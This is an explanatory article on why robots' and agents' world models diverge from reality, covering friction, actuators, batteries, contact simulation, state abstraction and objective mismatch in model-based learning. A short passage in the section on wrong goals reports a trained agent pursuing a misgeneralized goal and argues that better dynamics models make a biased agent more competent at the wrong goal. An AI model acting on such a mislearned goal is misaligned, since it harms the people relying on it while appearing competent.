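# When a robot's or agent's model of the world is wrong: causes, adaptation to data, and the failures that remain

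## What a world model is and how it can be wrong

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. The agent may be a robot arm, a self-driving car or a program that plays a game, and the model may be a set of equations, a physics simulator or a trained neural network. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that distinguish such a model from other predictors: its predictions depend on the agent's actions, it can run forward for many steps, and the agent uses the results to make decisions. The dependence on actions matters more now that networks can generate convincing video. A network that produces the same plausible footage of a robot arm whatever command the arm receives can't help the agent choose a command, and the definition in *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the robotics work, excludes such a network.

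No world model matches the world exactly. Any difference between the two is called model mismatch, and it can make an agent act badly even when the agent has the right goal and plans well within its model.

### A puck on a table

Take a robot that has to push a puck to a target 1.0 m away, on a table whose edge is at 1.15 m. The robot gives the puck a speed v and lets go. Friction then slows the puck at the constant rate μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravity (9.81 m/s²). The puck stops after a distance

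d = v² / (2μg).

The formula comes from setting the puck's kinetic energy, ½mv², equal to the work done against friction, μmgd; the mass m cancels. The robot's model has μ = 0.30, so the robot picks a speed of 2.43 m/s to reach 1.0 m. The real table has μ = 0.25, so the puck travels 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 times as far as predicted, or 1.2 m, and falls off the edge.

The goal and the arithmetic were right, but the friction value was off by 0.05. Had the table's true friction been between 0.261 and 0.30, the puck would have overshot the target but stayed on the table.

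### States, actions and the loop

The *state* is the information about the world that matters for what happens next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines it as a minimal set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines the system's future. For the sliding puck, position and velocity are enough. An *action* is a command the agent can give, here the release speed. The *transition model*, or dynamics, written T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s.

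Agents rarely see the state directly. For example, a satellite positioning receiver measures where a robot is but not which way it faces. So a world model often includes an *observation model*, O(z | s), which gives the probability of each sensor reading z in a given state s. The agent then keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

The *reward* is a number that scores what happens. Suppose the robot earns 1 if the puck stops within 5 cm of the target, 0 if it stops elsewhere on the table, and −1 if it falls. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, and the *return* is the sum of rewards a policy collects:

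r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *horizon* is the number of steps over which an agent plans. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the agent effectively looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. *POMRL* (2022) and other work on planning with inaccurate models call this the effective planning horizon. In an example from the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent with γ = 0.95 and a step every tenth of a second looks about 2 seconds ahead. To predict that far, the agent repeatedly feeds the model's predicted state back in as the next starting point. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a *rollout*.

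These parts form a loop. The agent predicts where various sequences of actions would lead, chooses the one with the best predicted return, carries out its first action, observes the result, corrects its belief and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Real machines run several such loops at once. In a quadrotor that Gammelli and colleagues describe, a planner produces trajectories about 10 times a second, and a flight controller updates about 200 times a second to follow them. Frequent observation lets the agent correct for a good deal of model error as it goes. The puck is a harder case because the robot can do nothing more after releasing it.

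A second way to use a model is to train a policy inside it beforehand and then run the policy without further planning. The agent may then make no explicit predictions when it acts, but the model's errors are still present in what it learned. The term "model-free" can therefore be confusing, because it means that the learning algorithm itself builds no predictive model. A model-free algorithm that practises on a real robot avoids these prediction errors but needs much more real experience. If it practises in a simulator, the simulator is its world model, and the policy inherits the simulator's errors.

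### Equations, simulators and trained networks

The stopping-distance formula is the oldest kind of world model, an equation that someone wrote down. Gammelli and colleagues start from a similar equation, Newton's second law for a mass under a force, and rewrite it as a rule for how position and velocity change together. Such models are easy to inspect. For example, a person can see that friction enters the stopping-distance formula as a single constant and ask whether that is reasonable.

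A physics simulator combines many such equations, for rigid bodies, joints, motors and contacts, and solves them in small time steps. It often simulates cameras and other sensors as well. Current simulators run thousands of copies of a robot in parallel on graphics processors, and a policy can train on all of them at once.

Trained networks learn the dynamics from recorded experience. They usually compress each observation first, because predicting every pixel many steps ahead takes a lot of computation. Ha and Schmidhuber, whose 2018 work made the term "world model" popular in deep learning, reduced image frames of 64 × 64 pixels to 32 numbers and trained a second network to predict how those numbers change. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, predicts only rewards, good moves and the value of positions, and never reconstructs what the board or screen looks like. DreamerV4, by contrast,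 learned a large video model from 2,500 hours of people playing the game Minecraft, then improved a policy entirely inside that model.

Many authors reserve "world model" for networks of this last kind. But equations and simulators serve the same purpose, and an agent that relies on them can fail in the same way.

### Wrong numbers, wrong form, wrong sensing

The puck robot has a *parametric error*, meaning that its model has the right form but contains a wrong number. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the difference between simulated and real environments, lists overshooting and undershooting as the typical symptom.

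Now suppose the first half metre of the table has a friction coefficient of 0.30, but the rest is polished and has a coefficient of 0.20. Short shots that stop within the first half metre behave exactly as a model with μ = 0.30 predicts. The shot meant for 1.0 m loses speed more slowly on the polished part and would need 1.25 m to stop, as if μ were 0.24 throughout. No single value of μ reproduces both kinds of shot. This is a *structural error*, or misspecification, and a better measurement of μ cannot remove it. The model needs a second friction coefficient, or at least some way to represent the change in friction.

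Both of these are errors in the dynamics. Errors in sensing belong to the observation model, and the outcome alone may not show which kind of error caused it. For example, if the robot has the correct friction, 0.25, but a badly calibrated camera places the target 20 cm too far away, the robot aims for 1.2 m. The puck goes exactly where the robot sends it and falls off the table, just as before.

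### Being wrong and being unsure

A model can be wrong without its predictions showing any uncertainty. The puck robot's model uses a single friction value, μ = 0.30, so its prediction gives no sign that the shot is risky. A model that included uncertainty would predict a range of stopping distances, and the width of that range can come from two sources.

*Aleatoric uncertainty* (from the Latin *alea*, dice) is randomness in the process itself. If the robot's release speed varies by 5% from shot to shot, the stopping distance varies by about 10%, and more practice shots will give a better estimate of that variation but won't reduce it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from having too little data. If the robot has never tried this table, its estimate of the friction is uncertain, and a few measured shots would improve it.

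Whether variation counts as noise depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is normally treated as chance but becomes partly predictable for anyone who knows the coin's full physical state. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can resolve what another model treats as noise by tracking more variables. For instance, the scatter in the robot's release speed might depend on the temperature of its motor.

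Structural error fits neither heading well. A one-coefficient model cannot capture the seam in the table however much data it is given, so the remaining error could be called irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But a better model would remove that error, so it could also be called epistemic. *Position* (2025), a critique of these definitions, concludes that the classification depends on which definition one adopts.

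Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more data removes, and usually measured as the information that the unknown quantity carries about the outcome. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition and this measure are inconsistent. The proof uses an example with two regions. Results in the first region are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit decides the result in the second. All the training data come from the first region, which the hidden bit doesn't affect, so the uncertainty about the second region stays at exactly one bit however large the training set is. A single observation in the second region removes that uncertainty.

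The polished table is a similar case. If every practice shot stops within the first half metre, a thousand more will measure the friction there precisely but, unless something links the two surfaces, give no information about the surface beyond. One long shot would provide that information. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere removes. The second part is a bigger problem for robots, because their data come from places they have already been, and a new plan may take them somewhere else.

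### The reality gap and the performance gap

When the world model is a simulator, the usual name for the mismatch is the *reality gap*. Aljalbout and colleagues write it mainly as two quantities, one for dynamics and one for perception:

G_dyn = E₍s,a₎ [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = Eₛ [ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

Here D is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and E is an average over states and actions that occur in the real environment, so errors about situations that never arise there do not count. For the puck, D can be the distance between the predicted and actual stopping places, which is 0.20 m for the shot at 2.43 m/s.

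The *performance gap* belongs to a particular policy π. It is the difference between the expected return J of that policy in the simulator and in reality:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

In the model the shot earns 1. On the table it earns −1. The gap is 2, the largest that this reward allows.

The performance gap can be small or zero even when the model is wrong, because return depends on only some of what the model predicts. If the table were 1.5 m long and any stop within 25 cm of the target counted as a success, the same shot would still stop 0.20 m from where the model predicts. But it would earn 1 both in the model and in reality, so the performance gap would be zero. Alternatively, on the original table, the robot could push the puck slowly all the way to the target and release it at 0.1 m/s. The puck would then slide another 1.7 mm in the model and 2.0 mm in reality. The model's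 friction would still be just as wrong, but this policy hardly depends on it.

Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of reality is unachievable, and unnecessary if the policy tolerates the remaining differences. They cite experiments in which a model fitted to be accurate near high-return behaviour gave better control than one fitted to be equally accurate everywhere.

A small performance gap means only that the return in the model was a good forecast of the return in reality, which may still be low. The survey states the aim of transfer from simulation as minimising this gap. Taken literally, that aim is met perfectly by a robot that never touches the puck, since its return is 0 both in the model and on the table. The aim should be a high return in reality.

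Performance can also drop suddenly as the model gets worse. With the robot's original shot, the puck stops 5 mm short of the edge if the table friction is 0.262, but goes over if it is 0.260.

### A wrong model is not a wrong goal

The puck also ends up on the floor if the robot knows the friction exactly but is rewarded for the distance the puck travels. Its predictions are then correct but its goal is wrong, the reverse of the original case. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a wrong-goal failure in a trained agent that had learned to reach a coin in a fixed place. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still moved competently but went to the wrong spot.

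The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. Improving the transition model should make the agent more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is biased, this improvement can do harm, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Correcting μ from 0.30 to 0.25 saves the first robot's puck but not the second's.

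We can tell the two robots apart by comparing their predictions with the outcome. The first predicted that the puck would stop at 1.0 m, but it went over the edge. The second correctly predicted that the puck would go over the edge.

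## Why robot dynamics and the effects of controls are hard to specify

The puck robot's model depended on one number, the friction of the table, and that number was wrong. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a seven-joint robot arm with 98 numbers: ten per link for its mass, centre of mass and inertia, and four per joint for friction, motor inertia and an offset in the measured torque. None of these numbers describes contact between the arm and other objects.

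Errors can enter at every step between a command and its effect. Suppose a policy commands a four-legged robot to bend one knee to 40°. The command travels over a data link to a motor controller, the controller drives current from the battery through the motor, gears turn the knee, and the foot pushes on the ground. Sensors then measure the result, and the policy outputs its next command.

### From the command to the motor

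In most simulators an action takes effect at once, as Da, Turnau and colleagues note in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), but on a real robot commands arrive late. If a robot's knee is swinging at 5 radians per second, a delay of 20 milliseconds lets it move 0.1 radians, or about 6°, from the position the policy used to choose the command. A strong correction based on that old position can make the leg oscillate. Commands can also be lost, and real robots often have a routine that brings them gradually to a stop when too many messages go missing. Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators almost never include such routines, so the robot may freeze or jerk in ways that did not occur in training.

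Policies usually send a target angle, and a controller in the motor unit converts it to a torque τ with a rule such as

τ = k_p (q* − q) − k_d q̇

where q* is the target angle, q the measured angle, q̇ the joint's speed, and k_p and k_d are fixed gains. A simulator can copy this rule exactly. But manufacturers often add filters, rate limits and current limits that users can't inspect, and the drive electronics round each command to one of a finite number of levels. Very small commands may then produce no motion, so fine movements jitter or fail near zero speed.

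The usual simulated motor delivers the commanded torque immediately. In a real motor, the torque lags behind the command, and the maximum torque falls as the motor spins faster. Current simulators such as IsaacLab and mjlab have built-in motor limits, and many researchers use a simple formula for direct-current motors. According to *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026), the formula is acceptable at low and moderate speeds but not for sustained fast running. During fast running, electrical coupling inside the motor takes up part of the voltage, so a policy trained with the formula can command more torque than the motor can produce.

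In 2019 Hwangbo and colleagues replaced such formulas with an *actuator network*, a neural network that predicts the torque at each joint. They trained it on torque measurements from a quadruped whose motors act through springs. Policies trained with the network walked and recovered from falls on the real robot without further training. The approach suited only robots with torque sensors, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026). Later networks model an excavator's hydraulics and, in the 2026 paper, artificial muscles whose tendon friction changes with the robot's posture.

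For ordinary electric joints, a short physical model fitted to recorded motion can now do about as well as an actuator network. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) presents one such method, PACE, which is competitive with the network on the quadruped ANYmal. PACE needs about 20 seconds of joint-angle recordings made with the robot's legs in the air, while the network needs minutes of torque-sensor data. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (Chaikovskaia, Kovalev and colleagues, 2026) also works from recorded motion. The fitted values are harder to interpret than their names suggest. PACE's value for the motor's rotating inertia also absorbs errors in the link masses and effects of the firmware, and motion data may be unable to separate these. Leaving the actuator out is still worse, because policies trained without any actuator model can fail even at low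 speed, and compensating would take heavy domain randomisation (training across many simulators with varied parameters).

### The battery

Most simulators don't model the battery, so the simulated motors are as strong at the end of a run as at the start. A lithium-polymer cell falls from 4.2 V when full to about 3.2 V when empty. *L1Quad* (2023) reports that a quadrotor's thrust at the same motor command falls with the square of the voltage. An empty battery would therefore give 58% of the original thrust. In the paper's test, a quadrotor hovering at 1 m with a 0.5 kg payload lost height as the battery drained, unless an adaptive controller compensated.

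Voltage also dips briefly whenever the motors draw a lot of current. The humanoid in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) drew so much current during a jump that its voltage collapsed and it browned out. Its developers then added a voltage model to the simulator and a penalty for voltage sag to the reward, and no brownout occurred in any hardware trial.

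Even a carefully fitted battery model leaves some error. In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) built a battery model for a 38 g quadrotor and trained policies with and without a voltage reading. On a circle of 1 m radius at 3.84 m/s, the real drone strayed by 8.5 cm without the reading and 7.2 cm with it. At 4.08 m/s, the simulator predicted smaller errors than the drone made. A replay of one policy showed similar voltages in the simulator and the real drone, but the real motors hit their limits more often. The team listed possible causes, such as errors in the estimated position, but did not settle on one.

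### Gears, joints and links

Simulators usually treat links as rigid and joints as ideal hinges. Real links bend under load, and real gears have *backlash*, a small gap between the teeth. When the motor reverses, it turns through this gap before the joint moves. In a leg 0.8 m long, half a degree of backlash at the hip lets the foot move 7 mm. A controller that repeatedly corrects for such an error can make the leg vibrate.

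Feedback can hide errors of this kind. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) describes a test in which a quadruped rocked its body five times a second with one foot on a force plate. Four versions of the simulator matched the hardware's rocking speed to within 5%, but their errors in the force under the foot varied widely. An engineer who checked only the motion would have accepted all four, even though that force determines whether the foot slips.

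### What happens when surfaces touch

Contact is the hardest part to model. Where two surfaces meet, atoms repel each other and microscopic rough spots stick, deform and interlock. Simulating this directly is intractable for a whole robot, as Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*. Practical models reproduce only the large-scale effects: bodies don't pass through each other, and sliding bodies lose energy.

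*Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules for rigid bodies in contact. The contact force has a part N perpendicular to the surface and a part F along it.

- The surfaces can push but not pull, and they exert no force on each other while separating.
- Friction has a limit in proportion to the perpendicular force: F ≤ μN.
- During sliding, friction is at that limit and points directly against the motion.

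Each contact is sticking, sliding or separating. A robot with four feet on the ground has 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations of these states, and the state of each foot depends on the forces at the others.

A small error in a model's friction coefficient, μ, can make it predict that an object will stick when it will actually slide. A box on a ramp tilted at 15° sticks if μ is above tan 15°, which is 0.268. With the puck robot's value of 0.30, the box never moves. With the true value of 0.25, it accelerates at 0.17 m/s² and slides 0.77 m in three seconds. The same friction error made the puck travel 20% too far, but here the model predicts no motion at all. The same problem arises when a hand grips a cup barely hard enough to hold it.

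The three rules are hard to solve together, so most simulators relax at least one. Le Lidec and colleagues reimplemented the main versions and tested them on a cube sliding across a plane.

The friction limit μN is the same in every direction, so the permitted forces form a round cone. A common simplification in simulators is to replace this cone with a four-sided pyramid, which makes the equations easier. Friction along the pyramid's diagonals can then reach √2 μN, 41% too much, so a puck sent diagonally would stop after 0.71 m instead of 1.0 m. In other directions, friction no longer points directly opposite the motion, and the simulated cube drifted sideways. A pyramid with more faces reduces the error but takes longer to compute.

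MuJoCo and Drake, two widely used simulators, keep the round friction cone but relax the rule that a contact can't push and separate at the same time. A sliding object therefore hovers at a height of Δt·μ·v, where Δt is the simulator's time step, μ the friction coefficient and v the sliding speed. For μ = 0.3 and v = 2 m/s, this is 0.6 mm with a step of 1 ms and 6 mm with a step of 10 ms. The test cube bounced along the plane and lost energy at the wrong rate. RaiSim, another simulator, restores the rule but lets friction point slightly away from the direction opposite the sliding.

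Other models let the bodies overlap a little and push them apart with a spring and a damper. Real materials also give slightly, but Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, observe that roboticists often choose the stiffness to make the simulation fast. Softness along the surface does more harm because it removes dry friction. Objects that should stay still creep or oscillate, and a firmly gripped tool can slide slowly out of a simulated hand.

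Most of these models also apply the contact force at isolated points, and a single point cannot resist twisting as the sole of a foot can. Acosta and colleagues replayed real jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, and found that the simulated body twisted too much when the robot landed on the back of its feet. They suspect that point contact caused the excess twisting. Finding the contact points is also difficult. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for doing so, in which none gave correct contacts in every test.

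In some cases the rules have many solutions. A robot standing on four feet can press them inwards against each other with more or less force and still not move. The solver's choice of solution doesn't change the predicted motion, but it matters to a policy that relies on force sensors.

How much the contact model matters depends on the task. Le Lidec and colleagues had a simulated quadruped walk under several contact models. On flat ground with good grip (μ = 0.9), where the feet mostly stick, the choice of model hardly affected its speed. On bumpy, slippery ground (μ = 0.3), the speeds soon diverged. Acosta and colleagues compared three simulators with 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. After they tuned each simulator's contact parameters, the average position error was 1.4 cm in Drake, 1.5 cm in Bullet and 2.5 cm in MuJoCo. The simulators got the general motion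 right, but sometimes the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and came to rest on a different face. *CLASH* (2026) similarly concludes that current simulators give a useful first approximation of the state after an impact, which real data can then correct.

### Surroundings, people and sensors

Simulated floors have one friction value and no debris, and simulated objects have simpler shapes than real ones. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on a robot hand, notes that simulators mostly omit material softness and rolling resistance, so policies don't learn to use touch well.

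People are even harder to model. A simulated person usually follows a preset path with a few basic reactions to the robot. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a policy can learn never to slow down.

The robot observes all this through its sensors, and simulated sensors are too accurate. Aljalbout and colleagues list lens flare and distortion from moving cameras, missing depth readings at the edges of objects, and motion sensors that drift. Many simulators replace these effects with independent random noise of fixed size. Averaging a hundred readings reduces independent errors of 1 cm to 1 mm, but an error that is the same in every reading stays at 1 cm. A policy trained with independent noise will therefore rely too heavily on the average of its readings.

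### Time steps and sensitivity

Simulators advance time in steps, and the steps introduce errors even when the equations are right. A common scheme updates the speed from the acceleration, then the position from the new speed. A ball that falls for one second drops 4.905 m. With steps of 10 ms, the scheme gives 4.954 m, about 5 cm too far. Steps of 1 ms cut the error to 5 mm but take ten times as many calculations. Contact makes long steps riskier, because a fast object can be deep inside the floor before the simulator detects the collision. In *PaletteSim*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two current simulators with 20 ms steps. Position and speed stayed within preset limits in only 70% of rollouts in MJWarp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, and 50% in PhysX.

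Some motions also amplify tiny differences. *DiffNeuSim* (2026) compares a new simulator with MuJoCo on the Unitree G1 humanoid. After one 20 ms step, the simulators agreed to within rounding error. After three seconds of the same commands without feedback, the robots' positions differed by 0.31 mm, about as much as rounding errors alone produce within a single simulator. This difference is harmless for a robot that uses feedback to correct itself, and two policies trained in the new simulator worked in MuJoCo without changes. But when a tossed cube balances on its edge, a difference far too small for any sensor to measure determines which face it lands on. Air turbulence is similarly unpredictable in detail, so even an excellent model can give only probabilities.

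### Unmeasured, changing or outside the model

Many parameters in a robot's model are wrong because nobody measured them. Engineers can measure the friction between two surfaces with a tilt test, the mass of a part with a scale, and the delay of a data link with timestamps. But each arm has a hundred such parameters, and every object it might touch adds more, so engineers tend to use catalogue values or defaults.

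Other numbers change after someone has measured them. The battery drains within minutes, and motors warm up. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so a motor winding that is 60°C hotter has nearly a quarter more resistance and draws less current at the same voltage. Over months, gears wear and their backlash grows. The robot then gradually behaves differently or starts to vibrate, although its software is the same.

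The remaining errors lie in the form of the simulator, but they can look like wrong parameter values. In the cube tosses, a tilt test gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the best-fitting values were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each value compensated for effects that the simulator leaves out. In *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017) fitted six contact models to measured impacts. They found a limit to the accuracy of such models, and parameters that were hard to interpret physically.

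In a recent example, Son and colleagues tried several simulators with various masses to predict where a box would land in one recorded toss, and the best prediction was still 7.0 mm off. They then trained a network on four simulators, with an extra setting that blends their contact behaviour, and fitting this setting reduced the error to 0.10 mm. On tosses they had not used for fitting, the error was only 8.1% lower than with the best single simulator's setting. The blend still can't represent backlash or bending, because none of the four simulators included them in the training data.

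### How large the measured gaps are

Recent comparisons with hardware give a sense of scale.

| Robot and task | Difference between simulator and hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two seven-joint arms following a human operator's movements for 33 s | 0.35° to 2.0° in joint angle, 0.7 to 4.0 N·m in torque, depending on the joint | Yang and colleagues |
| Several robots picking, sorting, stacking and folding (22 robot–task pairs) | −0.11 to +0.08 in task score, 0.04 on average | Yang and colleagues |
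| 38 g quadrotor racing through gates | about 0.1 s in laps of roughly 5 s | Sánchez Roncero and colleagues |
| Tossed box, best of the tested simulators | 7.0 mm at the landing point | Son and colleagues |

The task scores are the most encouraging of these results, since they cover cloth and other objects that are hard to simulate. But Yang and colleagues trained the policies on data from real robots and used the simulator only to test them. The policies therefore couldn't learn behaviors that work only in the simulator, so the gap could be larger for a policy trained in simulation.

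More accurate parameters did not always help. Yang and colleagues compared 14 of the pairs before and after they fitted the simulator to recorded data. The average gap fell from 0.055 to 0.044. Eight pairs improved and five stayed the same, but the gap grew in one task, which required a robot to recognise sizes. This could be chance, or the original simulator may have contained two errors that partly cancelled, so correcting one exposed the other.

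## What an abstract model can safely leave out

Any model quick enough to plan with leaves out most of the world. An omission matters when it would change what the agent decides to do. The puck's stopping-distance formula, for example, can safely leave out the puck's colour and mass, but not the polished part of the table.

What a model can leave out depends partly on which actions the agent has. The model can omit the puck's mass only because the robot sets the release speed. If the robot instead pushes with a chosen force over a fixed distance, a puck twice as heavy travels half as far in total, so the model needs the mass.

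### Merging states

*State abstraction* means sorting detailed states into groups and modelling only the groups. The standard test of whether a grouping is safe is *bisimulation*. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group if, for every action a, they earn the same reward and have the same chance of leading to each group C:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ_{s′∈C} T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ_{s′∈C} T(s′ | s₂, a)

The two states may lead to different members of a group, as long as the totals for each group agree.

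Suppose a robot has to get through closed doors, half of which are locked. Locked and unlocked doors look the same, and the robot's model merges them into a single state, "closed". This merger fails the test because, although both kinds of door earn the same reward, a push leads to "open" with probability 1 from an unlocked door and 0 from a locked one.

Suppose an engineer fits the merged model to a record of first pushes. Half of them worked, so the model gives every push a 50% chance of success and predicts a 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, chance that five pushes will open a door. The true chance is 50%, because a door that doesn't open on the first push is locked. The robot therefore keeps pushing a locked door when it should fetch a key.

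When locked and unlocked were separate states, the present state was enough to predict the future. Once they are merged, the future also depends on whether an earlier push failed, which the model does not record. The fitted chance that a push succeeds also depends on how the robot behaved while it collected the data. If it had pushed each closed door up to five times, 100 doors would have given 50 successes in 300 pushes, and the fitted chance would be one in six. The engineer can repair the model by keeping the two kinds of door separate and giving the robot a belief about which kind it faces. Adding to the state whether a push has already failed works equally well here.

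Exact bisimulation is too strict for most robots, since it forbids merging two patches of floor with friction coefficients of 0.300 and 0.301. Looser versions merge states that behave almost alike. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) points out that this makes the merged model's predictions slightly wrong. Someone then has to work out how much the error can reduce the robot's return. Networks that compress camera images into a few numbers also merge states, usually with no guarantee that the merged states behave alike.

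### Plans that work only in symbols

Symbolic planning uses a much coarser abstraction. The state is a list of facts, such as "the cup is on the table", and each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. "Pick up the cup" might look like this:

- Preconditions: the cup is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the hand is empty.
- Effects: the robot is holding the cup, the cup is no longer on the table, and the hand is no longer empty.

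To put the cup away, the planner searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when that action begins, and finds "pick up the cup, put the cup in the cupboard". Because it ignores geometry, it can plan dozens of such steps quickly.

Now suppose the cupboard shelf has only slightly more headroom than the cup needs. The robot can grip the cup from above or from the side, but a hand on top of the cup won't fit into the cupboard. If the robot grips the cup from above, every precondition for putting it on the shelf holds, yet no arm motion can do it. The fact "holding the cup" covers both grips, although only the side grip lets the robot put the cup away, just as "closed" covered two kinds of door.

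Robots therefore need a second stage, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as translating high-level decisions into physically realisable motions. For each symbolic step, a task-and-motion planner picks a grip or a placement, calculates joint angles that would put the hand there, and searches for a path that avoids collisions. If it finds none, it may try another placement, then return to the earlier step and try another grip. If nothing works because, say, a tall jar stands in front of the cup, it can add the missing fact ("the jar blocks the cup") to the symbolic problem and make a new plan that moves the jar first.

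Backing up can be slow because ten grips and ten placements make 100 combinations for a two-step plan, and each further choice multiplies the number. Many motion planners also sample arm positions at random, so they cannot prove that no path exists. They give up after a time limit, and the robot may discard a plan that would have worked. The collision check also relies on a model, which may place the cup 2 cm from its true position. So the robot should also check the effects of its actions as it goes, for example by testing whether its fingers have closed on anything, and replan if they haven't.

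### Two models that match until the loop closes

The doors and the cup suggest that a model should at least predict well the things it does include. For control, even this can mislead. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through an example from Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*. It compares three models, written as transfer functions, which are a compact notation for how an output responds to an input over time:

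P₁ = 100/(s + 1)

P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

P₃ = 100/(s − 1)

With a constant input of 1, the output of P₁ climbs to 100 over a few seconds. P₂ is the same system with two extra lags of 25 milliseconds each, roughly what a motor and its electronics might add. The two outputs never differ by more than about 4.5, and with noisy readings they are hard to tell apart in a plot. P₃ is unstable, and its output reaches 639 after two seconds and keeps growing.

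Unit feedback sets the input to the target minus the output, u = r − y, so the system keeps correcting its own error. The results reverse:

| Model | Constant input, no feedback | Unit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | settles at 100 | settles at 0.990 of the target |
| P₂ | settles at 100, almost in step with P₁ | oscillates more and more widely |
| P₃ | grows without limit | settles at 1.010 of the target |

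P₁ stands for the equation ẏ = −y + 100u, where ẏ is the output's rate of change. Substituting u = r − y gives ẏ = −101y + 100r. P₃ stands for ẏ = y + 100u, and the same substitution gives ẏ = −99y + 100r. P₃'s tendency to run away contributes +1 to the coefficient of y and the feedback contributes −100, so the total is nearly the same as for P₁. Both outputs settle within about 50 milliseconds.

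That speed is what makes P₂ unstable. Lags of 25 milliseconds hardly show in a response that takes seconds, but they are long compared with a correction that takes a few hundredths of a second. By the time a correction takes effect the output has already passed the target, so the feedback pushes it further the wrong way. The behaviour of P₂ under feedback depends on the roots of

0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + 101 = 0.

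A cubic with positive coefficients is stable only if the product of the middle two exceeds the product of the outer two. Here the products are 0.053 and 0.063, so the system is unstable. It swings about seven times a second, and the swings double in size about every half second.

Control engineers have a suitable measure of distance, the ν-gap, which ranges from 0 for identical systems to 1. JuliaControl computes a ν-gap of 0.89 between P₁ and P₂ but only 0.02 between P₁ and P₃. A controller that stabilises a model with a certain margin is guaranteed to stabilise every system whose ν-gap from that model is no larger than the margin.

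A model can sometimes leave out the lags safely. If the controller multiplies the error by 0.2 before applying it, P₂ is stable by a comfortable margin, though it settles about 5% below the target instead of 1%. P₁ and P₃, however, behave differently when the controller multiplies the error by 0.005. That is too weak to stabilize P₃, whose output keeps growing, while P₁ remains stable. Whether two models are interchangeable therefore depends on the set of controllers used with them.

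### Better predictions, worse control

Learned models have the same problem, because people usually train them for predictive accuracy. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training makes the recorded next states as likely as possible under the model, but the planner uses the model to choose actions that yield high reward. The training therefore doesn't distinguish errors that reduce reward from errors that don't.

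The team trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward it earned. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend on data spread over the whole range of states. When the team trained cart models on this broader data, the controller's reward peaked and then fell while the prediction error on held-out data was still shrinking.

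They then took one cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The search could alter only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, but it found a version that earned 98 and had a slightly better likelihood. The commands planned with the two models looked similar except around one moment, and that difference was enough to spoil the run. Because the search was looking for a bad model, it shows that such models exist but not how often ordinary training produces them. The scatter among the 3,400 models is better evidence of that.

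As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to states near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce. But models trained only on points very close to the path did worse, because the planner's random variation carried the cart into states outside the training data. The method also needs a good path in advance, which a robot learning a new task doesn't have.

### Predicting values instead of next states

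A more radical remedy is to stop asking the model for correct next states. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there. A planner often needs only one quantity from its model, the reward for an action plus the average value of where it leads:

(𝒯_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

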